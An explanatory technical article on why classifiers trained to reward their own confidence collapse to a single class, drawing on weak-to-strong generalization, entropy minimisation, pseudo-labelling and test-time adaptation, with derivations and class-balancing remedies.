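# Why models trained on their own confidence collapse to one class, and how class balancing prevents it

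## What is a self-confidence objective, and what does collapse to one class mean?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and a classifier is confident about an input when it puts nearly all the probability on one class. Developers usually train classifiers on examples with known answers. When good answers are scarce, they sometimes add a self-confidence objective, which is a training loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) that rewards the model for being confident in its current predictions, whether or not they are correct. This can help a model that already sorts most inputs correctly, but a model can also satisfy the objective perfectly by giving every input the same answer with full confidence. Single-class collapse is the failure in which a model ends up predicting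 the same class for all, or nearly all, inputs.

### The weak-to-strong setting

A prominent use of such an objective comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They finetuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct answers and had it label new examples. They then finetuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The small model is the weak supervisor and the large one the strong student. For comparison, they also finetuned a copy of the large model on correct answers, and its performance serves as a ceiling for the student.

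The student may be right where its supervisor is wrong, because a large model has probably picked up most of what a task requires during its original training, and the labels need only indicate which task it is. But the student may instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, since the labels contain them. Burns and colleagues measured the outcome as the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, whereas a student that copied the supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

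In tests by Burns and colleagues on 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training on weak labels recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap. Adding a self-confidence term raised that to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the term did slightly worse than plain training, so the large gain appeared only when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The research group EleutherAI later tried the method with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This result is weak evidence either way about the large gains, because Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect with models of that size.

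### Cross-entropy, entropy and hardening

Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, with class 1 for correct and class 0 for incorrect. The supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.6. This is a soft label, meaning a probability instead of a definite choice. The student currently gives class 1 a probability of 0.2.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction $f$ fits a label $y$:

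$$\mathrm{CE}(f, y) = -\,y\log f - (1-y)\log(1-f)$$

With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy between the label 0.6 and the student's output of 0.2 is 1.055. Training lowers it by moving the student's output towards 0.6, where the cross-entropy reaches its minimum of 0.673.

Entropy is what remains when the prediction also serves as the label:

$$H(f) = -f\log f - (1-f)\log(1-f)$$

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. It is 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5, 0.500 for 0.2, 0.056 for 0.01, and zero for 0 or 1. The formula no longer contains the label $y$, so a confident mistake scores as well as a confident correct answer.

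Hardening turns a probability into 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's output of 0.2 becomes 0. A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces this way for an unlabelled example and then trains on. The cross-entropy of 0.2 against the pseudo-label 0 is 0.223, and it falls to zero as the student's output falls to 0. Training a model on its own hardened predictions therefore pushes each output towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

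### The mixed loss

Burns and colleagues combined the supervisor's soft label $f_w$ with the student's own hardened prediction $\hat f$:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

The confidence weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the two terms merge into one:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f,\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f\big)$$

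The student trains towards a single target, a weighted average of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own current prediction. We can assume for now that the hardening threshold is 0.5, although Burns and colleagues reset it for every batch (the small group of examples that a model processes in one training step).

In the running example, the supervisor's label is 0.6 and the student's prediction is 0.2, which hardens to 0. With $\alpha = 0$ the target is 0.6, so training raises the prediction past the threshold and the student switches to the supervisor's answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is 0.3, so training raises the prediction a little without changing the student's answer. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is 0.15, so training lowers the prediction and makes the student more confident in an answer that contradicts the supervisor's.

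The confidence term lets the student keep its answer when the weak label disagrees, on the assumption that a strong student is often right in such cases. Burns and colleagues found some support for this assumption, because the term reduced agreement between student and supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong. But the formula does not distinguish a student that is right to disagree from one that is reinforcing its own error.

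Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, no weak label, however confident, can put an example's target on the other side of the 0.5 threshold from the student's current prediction. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.75 for their largest students and to 0.5 for the others. At those values, the supervisor can reverse the student's answer on an example only indirectly, through what the student learns from other examples. However, they started $\alpha$ at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels have full influence at the start, before the student's predictions take over.

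Hardening is optional. EleutherAI notes in its write-up that if the student's raw probability replaces the hardened one, the confidence term becomes the entropy of the student's prediction, so the loss penalises uncertainty. Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy loss and a loss that rewarded predictions for being far from 0.5. In finetuning, both generally did worse than the mixed loss with hardening.

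### Where the objective came from

None of this began with language models. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, wanted to use unlabelled data alongside a small labelled set. Theory suggested that unlabelled examples help mostly when the classes overlap little, so they wrote that expectation into the training criterion as a preference for low entropy:

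$$\text{fit to the labelled data} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{entropy on the unlabelled data}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives a version of self-training, an older procedure in which a learner labels the examples it is confident about and then retrains on them. On simulated data with two equally likely classes, the method had an average error of 14.1%, a modest improvement on the 14.9% for the same kind of model trained without the unlabelled data. With every label known, the error was 10.4%. Cross-validation (scoring each setting on held-out examples) acted as a safeguard. When Grandvalet and Bengio built a case in which the clusters in the data were unrelated to the labels, it chose values of $\lambda$ close to zero, which effectively switched the entropy term off. This safeguard needs trustworthy labels, but the weak-to-strong problem concerns cases where nobody will have them.

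Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, simplified the method for neural networks. Pseudo-labelling treats the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label for each unlabelled example, and recomputes that label at every update. Lee increased the weight on the unlabelled loss gradually, since too much weight too early disturbs training. On handwritten digits with 100 labelled examples, test error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee called the method equivalent to entropy minimisation, which is only roughly true. For an output of 0.2, the entropy is 0.500 and the pseudo-label loss is 0.223, but both losses are zero at complete confidence. Lee's labelled sets had equal numbers of every digit, and Grandvalet and Bengio also used balanced classes, so neither paper did much to test what happens when one class dominates.

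The mixed loss descends directly from *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014). Some of their labels were wrong and others were missing, so they trained on a weighted average of the given label and the model's own current prediction. The "soft" version keeps the prediction as a probability, which they noted amounts to entropy minimisation. The "hard" version turns it into a definite class. For a detector of people in images, which makes a yes-or-no decision at each candidate location, they used a fixed threshold of one half. Replacing the noisy label with a weak model's soft label turns the hard version into the mixed loss above. On digits with corrupted labels, however, Reed and colleagues got their best hard results with 20% of the target coming from the model itself, whereas Burns and colleagues went up to 75%. Reed and colleagues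 warned that a learner too sceptical of its labels could end up as a "delusional agent".

### A constant answer in numbers

Suppose we test two classifiers for a two-class problem on two sets of 1,000 examples, one with 500 examples of class 1 and the other with 900. The first classifier always outputs 0.9 or 0.1 and is right on 88% of the examples in each class. The second ignores its input and always outputs 1.

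| | Mean entropy | Accuracy, 500 of class 1 | Accuracy, 900 of class 1 | Accuracy on class 0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working classifier | 0.325 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Constant classifier | 0 | 50% | 90% | 0% |

Judged by entropy, the constant classifier is the better of the two on both sets, and it would be on any other set, because its entropy is zero whatever the truth. *ZeroSiam* (2025), a paper on the entropy of predictions at test time, describes this as a shortcut: near-certain outputs for all inputs minimise entropy trivially. On the balanced set, accuracy exposes the problem at once, as the score is that of a coin flip. On the skewed set the constant classifier wins on accuracy too, despite getting every single example of class 0 wrong. Anyone who watched only the training loss and the overall accuracy would pick the broken model. (Had class 0 been the majority, the same model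 would have scored 10%.)

Burns and colleagues balanced their language test sets, so the accuracy of a student that collapsed there would have dropped to 50%. On skewed data, overall accuracy can hide collapse, so one has to check accuracy within each class or compare the proportion of inputs the model assigns to each class with the true proportion. Some measures designed for skewed data can also miss collapse. EleutherAI scored its models by ROC AUC, the probability that a random member of class 1 gets a higher output than a random member of class 0. A student whose outputs all lie between 0.80 and 0.99 assigns everything to class 1 at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUC is perfect if it ranks every member of class 1 above every member of class 0.

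Real cases look much like the constant row of the table. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of breast tissue images that was trained on one hospital's data and then moved to another hospital. There it underwent test-time adaptation, which means updating a trained model on the unlabelled data it meets in use, here by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Normal tissue appeared in 49.6% of the images, but the classifier called 85.0% of all the images normal before adaptation and 100.0% afterwards. Such skew reinforces itself. *CAMA* (2026) proves that once the model ranks the same class first for every example in a batch, lowering the entropy drives that class's average probability towards 1.

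### Other things that go by the name of collapse

Nielen and colleagues call the failure they describe "model collapse", but the phrase more often means something else. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it for the worsening of generative models (models that produce text or images) when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Even within that meaning, they counted eight different definitions across 28 publications. The definition closest to single-class collapse is the loss of variety. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe a limiting case in which each generation of a language model learns only from the last one's output, and all the probability eventually lands on one outcome. That process comes from the training data and runs over successive generations of models, whereas single-class collapse comes from the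 loss and can happen within one training run. The standard advice for the generative problem, to keep enough real data in the mix, doesn't carry over directly, because the inputs on which a self-confidence objective collapses are usually real already.

Neural collapse is a different phenomenon, often a desirable one, in which the network keeps its classes sharply distinct. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) introduced the term for what happens when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. The network's internal representations of the examples in each class move closer together until they nearly match the class average. Xie and Hu add that the class averages end up as far apart as possible.

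The concept closest to one-class collapse is representation collapse, which *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) defines as the state in which a model maps many distinct inputs to nearly the same internal point. When the collapse is complete, no classifier built on those representations can tell the classes apart, and accuracy falls to $1/N$ with $N$ balanced classes. In a partial form, which *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) calls dimensional collapse, the points stay distinct but occupy fewer dimensions than the model has available. Complete representation collapse forces a constant prediction, but a constant prediction doesn't imply representation collapse. A classifier can place every input on the same side of its decision boundary while the representations remain perfectly distinguishable, and moving the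 threshold would then recover the classes.

Yao and colleagues also observe that their kind of collapse cannot occur when the labels are fixed. When the labels have learnable representations, the model can reduce its error by moving the input and label representations together instead of learning the task. Pseudo-labels have the same weakness because they change whenever the model does.

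## Why does rewarding confidence push a model towards one class?

A model can be fully confident either by classifying every example correctly or by giving them all the same class. Training can move towards the second outcome because a confidence reward pushes each prediction further in the direction it already leans. All examples share the model's parameters, so a push on one example also moves the others. When more examples lean towards one class, their combined push can carry the rest across the decision boundary.

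*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens in image segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. In binary segmentation, each pixel belongs either to the foreground, such as a skin lesion, or to the background. One image therefore supplies thousands of predictions, and often one class has many more pixels than the other.

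### The push on a single prediction

A two-class model first computes a logit $z$, which can be any real number, and then converts it to a probability $p = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of zero gives 0.5, and positive logits favour class 1. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -\,z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Training moves the logit against the derivative, so a positive logit rises and a negative one falls.

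The size of the push depends on how confident the prediction already is. The table compares it with the push from cross-entropy when the true label is the opposite of the model's answer.

| Size of logit | Confidence | Entropy push, towards more confidence | Cross-entropy push, back towards the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.118 | 0.622 |
| 1.54 | 82% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
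| 3 | 95% | 0.136 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 | 0.993 |

Minimizing entropy does not push a completely undecided prediction either way. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 82% and then fades almost exponentially. A confident mistake therefore gets almost no push from entropy, whereas cross-entropy with the correct label pushes hardest on confident mistakes. The entropy push on a mistaken prediction also points away from the correct answer at every level of confidence. Only other examples can correct the mistake, through the shared parameters, and their pushes fade too as they become confident.

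The same pattern holds for any number of classes. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, split the entropy into two terms and differentiated each. Adding their results together gives the push on the logit of class $i$:

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\Big(z_i - \sum_j p_j z_j\Big)$$

A class gains if its logit is above the probability-weighted average of all the logits, and the factor $p_i$ keeps the movement small for classes with low predicted probability. Ma and colleagues call the fading of this movement at high confidence "reward collapse", which is different from collapse to a single class. They call the drift towards favoured classes "easy-class bias", and they observed it in an image classifier adapted on noisy pictures with equal numbers from every class. The drift therefore depends on the balance of the model's predictions, which can be uneven even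 when the data are balanced. Nielen and colleagues attribute the initial skew in predictions to a change in the data that moves the clusters of examples and partly merges them, while the classifier's boundary stays in place.

### When every logit shifts together

Wang and colleagues begin with the simplest case of shared parameters. Suppose the model assigns $n_0$ pixels to the background, each with logit $-a$, and $n_1$ pixels to the foreground, each with logit $+a$. Training can change only one number, $b$, which starts at zero and adds to every logit. This stands in for any update that moves the decision boundary without changing the order of the pixels. With $n = n_0 + n_1$, the derivative of the mean entropy is

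$$L'(b) = \frac{n_0\,f(a-b) - n_1\,f(a+b)}{n}, \qquad f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x))$$

where $f$ is the size of the entropy push from the table.

At the start the two values of $f$ are equal, so the direction in which $b$ moves depends only on the pixel counts, and a background majority moves it down. This takes the background pixels further from the boundary, where their push is stronger, and brings the foreground pixels closer to it, where their push is weaker. With 60 background pixels, 40 foreground pixels and $a = 0.5$, the derivative is 0.024 at $b = 0$ and 0.083 at $b = -0.3$. At $b = -0.5$ it is 0.118, and the foreground pixels are exactly on the boundary and contribute nothing. Past that point every pixel is on the background side and pushes $b$ down, so $b$ falls without limit.

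By the theorem, this happens for any step size whenever $n_0 > n_1$ and $a$ is at most about 0.77, so a majority of one pixel is enough if the initial predictions are no more than about 68% confident. A foreground majority produces an all-foreground mask in the same way.

The limit on $a$ simplifies the proof by ensuring that $f$ rises over the whole relevant range, but the result holds more widely. The slope of $\log f$ is $1/x - \tanh(x/2)$. Since $1/x$ is convex and $\tanh(x/2)$ is concave for positive $x$, the inequality used in the proof, $f(a-b) \ge f(a+b)$ for $b$ between $-a$ and 0, holds for every $a$ up to 1.54, or 82% confidence. Above that level, a bare majority is no longer enough. At $a = 2$, or 88% confidence, with small steps, the majority needs to be about 59%. This extension is not in the paper.

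A model can drift towards one class even when the classes are exactly balanced. With $n_0 = n_1$ the derivative is zero at $b = 0$, so the model stays there if nothing disturbs it. But for $a$ below 1.54 that point is a peak of the mean entropy, so any small disturbance sends $b$ further from zero, in one direction or the other.

Changing a real model's parameters does not move every logit by the same amount. Wang and colleagues therefore let the response of each pixel's logit to a small parameter step in a given direction differ between pixels. They also let the starting logits deviate a little from $\pm a$. The entropy step still drifts towards the background if the responses are similar enough and the predicted background outnumbers the predicted foreground by enough. The more the responses vary, the larger the majority has to be. This result establishes only the direction of a step from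 the starting point, and does not prove that the drift continues until the foreground is gone.

A model that cannot shift all its logits together behaves differently. Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a linear classifier with no constant term on two equally common classes, whose examples form clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. With the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), they proved that training on the model's own labels converges to the best classifier if the model starts out better than chance. This holds for hard labels and for a soft version that amounts to minimising entropy. The classifier cannot collapse to one class because its boundary always passes through the origin, which leaves half of the data on each side. Rewarding confidence therefore need not cause collapse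 on its own, though few practical models are unable to shift their logits together.

### Tests on real images

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation on a vision–language model, which matches image regions to text, so a user can name the foreground in words. They adapted the model to one unlabelled image at a time and reset it before the next. The four datasets contained 16,486 combinations of image and foreground class: skin lesions (ISIC), everyday objects (VOC), visually prominent objects (DUTS) and pets (OxPet). The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true foreground, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

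| Method | ISIC | VOC | DUTS | OxPet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.486 | 0.532 | 0.200 | 0.610 |
| Entropy, adjusting the text prompts | 0.006 | 0.253 | 0.087 | 0.700 |
| Entropy, adjusting the LayerNorm parameters | 0.427 | 0.542 | 0.184 | 0.627 |

LayerNorm layers rescale and shift a network's internal signals. Adjusting them to minimize entropy did modest damage on ISIC and changed little elsewhere, whereas adjusting the prompts made the lesions almost disappear from the predictions. This difference fits the theory, because prompt tuning changes only the text representation that the image is compared with, so it can change little besides the boundary between foreground and background.

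They also looked for the shared shift directly by taking one entropy step on the prompts and measuring how each pixel's logit changed. On ISIC, 99.2% of the change (measured as energy, the sum of squares) was common to all pixels, and the average movement was towards the background. On the other datasets, the common part was between 88.7% and 95.2%. The pushes from pixels predicted as foreground and those predicted as background pointed in nearly opposite directions, and on ISIC the background's total push was typically 17 times as strong. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism operates in a real model, at least for the first step.

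Wang and colleagues describe OxPet as a dataset where most pixels are foreground, so the theory predicts a drift towards the foreground. But the average drift was towards the background there too, and entropy tuning of the prompts raised the Dice score from 0.610 to 0.700. The drift may have gone that way because the total push depends on how confident the pixels are and how strongly each responds, as well as how many there are. By that measure, the background's push on OxPet was still 1.4 times as strong as the foreground's. If the original masks were too large, a moderate drift towards the background would have improved them. The same drift can evidently help or harm, depending on where the boundary was and how far it moves.

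They also report a correlation of 0.72 on ISIC between the imbalance in push and the presence of a collapsed mask. This is weaker evidence, because those masks had collapsed before any adaptation.

### Hardened labels resist longer

The mixed loss of Burns and colleagues rewards confidence through hardened predictions instead of entropy. Wang and colleagues do not analyse that case in their toy model, but the derivation is short. Let the threshold be 0.5, and let the model recompute its hardened labels at every step. The cross-entropy push on a logit is $p - \hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the hardened label, so while the foreground pixels remain above the threshold,

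$$L'(b) = \frac{n_0\,\sigma(b-a) - n_1\,\sigma(-a-b)}{n}$$

A background majority again moves $b$ downwards at first. But now the push from the foreground pixels grows as they approach the boundary, reaching one half at the boundary itself, whereas the entropy push there is zero. For $b$ to keep falling all the way to $-a$, the majority must outweigh the minority even at that point, which requires

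$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} > \frac{1+e^{2a}}{2}$$

For $a = 0.5$, the ratio must exceed about 1.86, which corresponds to a 65% majority. With a majority of only 60%, $b$ settles at about $-0.33$. Confidence on the foreground pixels drops from 62% to 54%, but their label does not change.

| Starting confidence | Majority that takes everything, entropy | Majority that takes everything, hardened labels |
|---|---|---|
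| 62% ($a = 0.5$) | any | 65% |
| 73% ($a = 1$) | any | 81% |
| 88% ($a = 2$) | 59% | 97% |

These figures assume small steps. A large step can move the minority examples across the decision boundary before their opposing gradient builds up. Their predicted labels then change, and their gradient pushes the model towards the majority class.

Hardening therefore makes it harder for the model to collapse but doesn't prevent it, and it didn't help on the segmentation data when the background dominated. Wang and colleagues trained the prompts on hardened labels that they refreshed after each step, without balancing the classes, and the Dice score on ISIC fell to 0.003, slightly below the result for entropy. When they kept the initial labels throughout, the score was 0.214. Both scores are far below the unadapted model's 0.486, but refreshing the labels to follow the model's predictions did much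 more damage than keeping them fixed, as one would expect if each shift in the boundary creates labels that lead to the next shift.

Their remedy is a set of class-balanced anchors. After each step they take the 20% of pixels with the highest confidence within each predicted class, average the cross-entropy separately within each class, and give the two averages equal weight. In the toy model, if the anchors are correct and do not change, the loss becomes

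$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-a+b}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{-a-b})$$

which has a single minimum at $b = 0$ whatever the numbers of pixels. The balanced version scored 0.587 on ISIC, against 0.003 without balancing, and it also improved the other three datasets. It does not assume that foreground and background have equal areas, because it equalises their influence on the update and leaves the model free to predict any proportion. But if one class has disappeared from the predictions altogether, it has no anchors and contributes nothing, so the method cannot bring it back. The evidence comes from one family of models, and on DUTS a rival method did better (0.340 against 0.296).

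A class can also disappear through a different feedback loop, in which wrong labels distort how the model represents a class. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses a classifier that represents each class by a bell curve and gives each example the label of the curve that fits it better. After each batch, the classifier moves each curve towards the examples it has just given that curve's label. If some members of class 1 receive label 0, the curve for class 0 moves towards class 1.

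Their formula implies that a constant error rate does only limited harm. If 20% of the examples with label 0 really belong to class 1, the centre of the class 0 curve settles a fifth of the way towards class 1. The model collapses only if the error share grows until it equals the share of class 1 in the data. By then the class 0 curve covers all the data, no example receives label 1, and the class 1 curve stops updating. Hoang and colleagues consider this state irrecoverable unless the model is reset to its original parameters. They imposed the growing error rate on the model instead of deriving it, so their analysis explains what growing errors lead to, but not why errors grow. A shared shift of the boundary is one possible reason.

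### Weak labels and the trap

In weak-to-strong training the supervisor's labels give the student an outside source of information. The following conditions come straight from the mixed loss, though Burns and colleagues do not derive them. Write $w$ for the weak label, and keep the threshold at 0.5. (Their actual threshold moves with the batch, which changes the calculation.) Suppose the student has collapsed and predicts class 1 for every example. Every hardened label is then 1, and the target for each example is $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha$. If the student is flexible enough to match its targets, its prediction stays in class 1 whenever

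$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha > \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \frac{\tfrac12 - \alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If every weak label in the data satisfies this condition, the collapse sustains itself.

| Confidence weight $\alpha$ | Weak labels that leave a collapse to class 1 in place |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.5 |
| 0.2 | above 0.375 |
| 0.4 | above 0.167 |
| 0.5 | above 0 |
| 0.75 | all, including 0 |

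*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) uses $\alpha = 0.2$ to limit the instability that the confidence term causes in small batches. With this weight, the supervisor pulls a student that has collapsed to class 1 back to class 0 on examples where it gives class 1 a probability below 0.375. But a small weight doesn't protect against collapse when the supervisor's probabilities are close to 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 on every example of class 0 and 0.6 on every example of class 1. It classifies everything correctly, but the collapsed student's targets are 0.52 and 0.68, so the student keeps predicting class 1 for every example.

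Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, an example's weak label can no longer reverse the student's answer on that example, so every assignment of examples to classes sustains itself, whether it is perfect, random or constant. The constant assignment is more likely than most of the others because the shared shift moves many examples in the same direction at once.

Collapse can sustain itself without being the best solution. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and an example with $w = 0.2$, so that the supervisor favours class 0. If the student agrees, its target is 0.1, and the lowest loss it can reach is the entropy of that target, 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the student predicts class 1 instead, the target is 0.6 and the lowest possible loss is 0.673 nats. A collapsed student has the higher loss on every example where the supervisor favours the other class, so its total loss is higher than that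 of a student that always agrees with the supervisor.

Collapse is then a trap, a state that small steps cannot leave although a better one exists. To move from class 1 to class 0, the student's prediction has to pass through 0.5, where the loss is 0.693 whatever the target. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the trap is shallow, because the loss in this example would have to rise by only 0.020 before it could fall. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the overriding student's target is 0.8 and its lowest loss is 0.500, so the loss would have to rise by 0.193, almost ten times as much.

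By the same arithmetic, agreeing with the supervisor gives the lower loss for any $\alpha$ below 1 whenever the weak label is not exactly 0.5. In this idealised setting, the best solution of the mixed loss is therefore a student that repeats all the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. A student that corrects its supervisor does so by staying in a state with a higher loss. The property that lets it keep a correct answer despite a bad label would also let it keep a constant answer despite good labels, so removing that property to prevent collapse would also prevent the corrections.

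At $\alpha = 1$, without the weak labels, the loss is zero whenever the student is fully confident, whichever classes it predicts. Predicting one class for everything is therefore a global minimum, tied with perfect classification. *The Arbitrary-Placement Problem in Entropy-Minimizing Selection, and a Residual-Entropy Formulation* (Shin and Shin, 2026) proves a version of this for systems that choose among candidates. Entropy approaches the same minimum whichever candidate receives all the weight, so minimizing entropy alone does not favour an informative choice over an arbitrary one.

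Entropy can be a poor guide to accuracy in practice. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of one entropy-based adaptation method on blurred images, with only the random seed changed. The final entropies lay between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy was only the fourth most accurate. These runs may not have collapsed, but the objective could not separate good solutions from bad ones even though every run started from the same model.

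### Why a gradual start helps

A student can get stuck at high $\alpha$, so its predictions when $\alpha$ becomes large matter a great deal. An untrained student could easily favor one class. Burns and colleagues built the student's two-class output from the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so a general preference for one of those tokens would shift every logit. If training began at $\alpha = 0.75$ with a threshold of 0.5, the first hardened labels would reproduce that preference and outweigh the weak labels.

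At the start of the warm-up, when $\alpha$ is zero, the student can keep giving a constant answer only if every weak label is above 0.5, meaning the supervisor also gives a constant answer. Otherwise the weak labels train the student to separate examples labelled above 0.5 from the rest. As $\alpha$ rises, the student's own predictions gain weight, but by then they reflect what it has learned from the supervisor. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 after about 13% of training, and for the others it reaches 0.5 only when the warm-up ends.

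A warm-up gives the student a better starting point but does nothing to restore balance later. Any skew the student has when $\alpha$ passes 0.5, including skew copied from the supervisor, enters its hardened labels, and the shared shift can then enlarge it. Burns and colleagues got negative results with confidence losses when the training data were highly imbalanced or when they left out their class-rebalancing step, which is another reason not to rely on a warm-up alone.

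## How often has collapse been observed, and what gives warning of it?

Most measurements of collapse come from test-time adaptation, because the model there trains on its own confidence with no labels to counteract it. In weak-to-strong training, the weak labels discourage a constant answer, and Burns and colleagues also rebalanced the classes, so a run that doesn't collapse is little evidence about the confidence term. Test-time adaptation benchmarks have true labels, which researchers hide from the model and use afterwards to find when its predictions went wrong and which class took over.

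### Tent and its early failures

In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced the method that most later work starts from. They considered a classifier applied to data unlike its training data, such as noisy or foggy photographs, with no labels for the new data and no copy of the old. They found that lower-entropy predictions were right more often and that heavier image corruption raised entropy, so they used entropy as a stand-in for error.

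Tent changes only the network's normalization layers, which standardise internal signals by a mean and a standard deviation, then multiply them by a scale and add a shift. For each incoming batch, Tent recomputes the means and standard deviations and takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower the entropy of the predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

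The main test was ImageNet-C, a set of photographs from 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the means and standard deviations alone.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues recognised that a model able to adjust each prediction separately would simply put all the probability on the likeliest class, so they optimised whole batches through shared parameters. This guards against the trivial solution for a single example, but not against giving every example the same confident answer, which minimises the loss on the whole batch. As the segmentation results showed, shared parameters also let a majority of examples pull predictions for the rest toward the same class.

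In one experiment in the Tent paper, adapting a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the model had settled on a single digit or was wrong in many different ways.

Niu, Chen and colleagues recorded the predicted classes in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends their 2023 work. Because Tent estimates means and standard deviations from the current batch, it becomes unreliable when batches are small, mix several kinds of corruption or contain mostly one class. Networks that normalise each image separately were steadier but could still collapse. Adapting one such network to images with Gaussian noise worked well at severity 3, but at severity 5 the network came to assign nearly every image to the same class.

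Whether adaptation helps also depends on how long it runs. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on three families of corrupted images. Accuracy first rose and then fell, with a turning point that varied between datasets. The network's representations of the images formed tighter clusters in both phases. The clusters stayed close to those of the training images in the first phase but drifted away in the second, and accuracy fell further where the drift was larger (a correlation of −0.79). This failure is broader than single-class collapse, because accuracy can also fall when several tight clusters all drift away from the training images.

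A longer run is not always harmful, however. Ma and colleagues adapted two networks to 15 kinds of corruption, either separately or in one continuous run. On a ResNet50, a standard image network, Tent raised accuracy from 31.5% to 40.0% in the separate runs but reached only 31.2% in the continuous one. On a vision transformer, it raised accuracy from 38.8% to 53.1% in the separate runs and to 58.6% in the continuous one. A number of steps that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

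### Skew before the first update

Nielen and colleagues (2026) studied why entropy minimisation helps a model on some data and ruins its predictions on other data. They compared the share of images the model assigned to each class before and after adaptation. The breast tissue images come from five hospitals with different stains and scanners, and a model trained on images from hospital 2 was then applied to images from hospitals 4 and 5. The other two cases come from ImageNet-C. The class shown is the one that dominated after adaptation.

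| Data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before adaptation, the model at hospital 5 predicted normal so often that it must have called at least 70% of the tumours normal. Adaptation then removed the remaining tumour predictions. At hospital 4, where the initial skew was smaller, adaptation brought the predicted class shares closer to the true ones.

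They attribute the difference to how far the new scanner or stain has already moved the clusters of images across the decision boundary. Tent doesn't change the final layer, which defines the boundary, but it changes the representations that reach that layer. Images with similar representations shift in similar ways, so entropy minimisation tightens whatever group it finds on each side. If most tumours are already on the normal side, it groups them more tightly with the normal tissue and pulls the remaining ambiguous cases to that side. The next update then starts with a larger majority on the normal side.

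In both collapsed cases in the table, a skew existed before the first update. Four illustrative cases are too few to show how much skew causes collapse, and the shared-shift calculation suggests that the threshold depends on confidence. In that simple model, a class needs a majority of about 65% to take over when the initial predictions are 90% confident, so a skew of 62.8% could be harmless at that confidence but cause collapse at a lower one.

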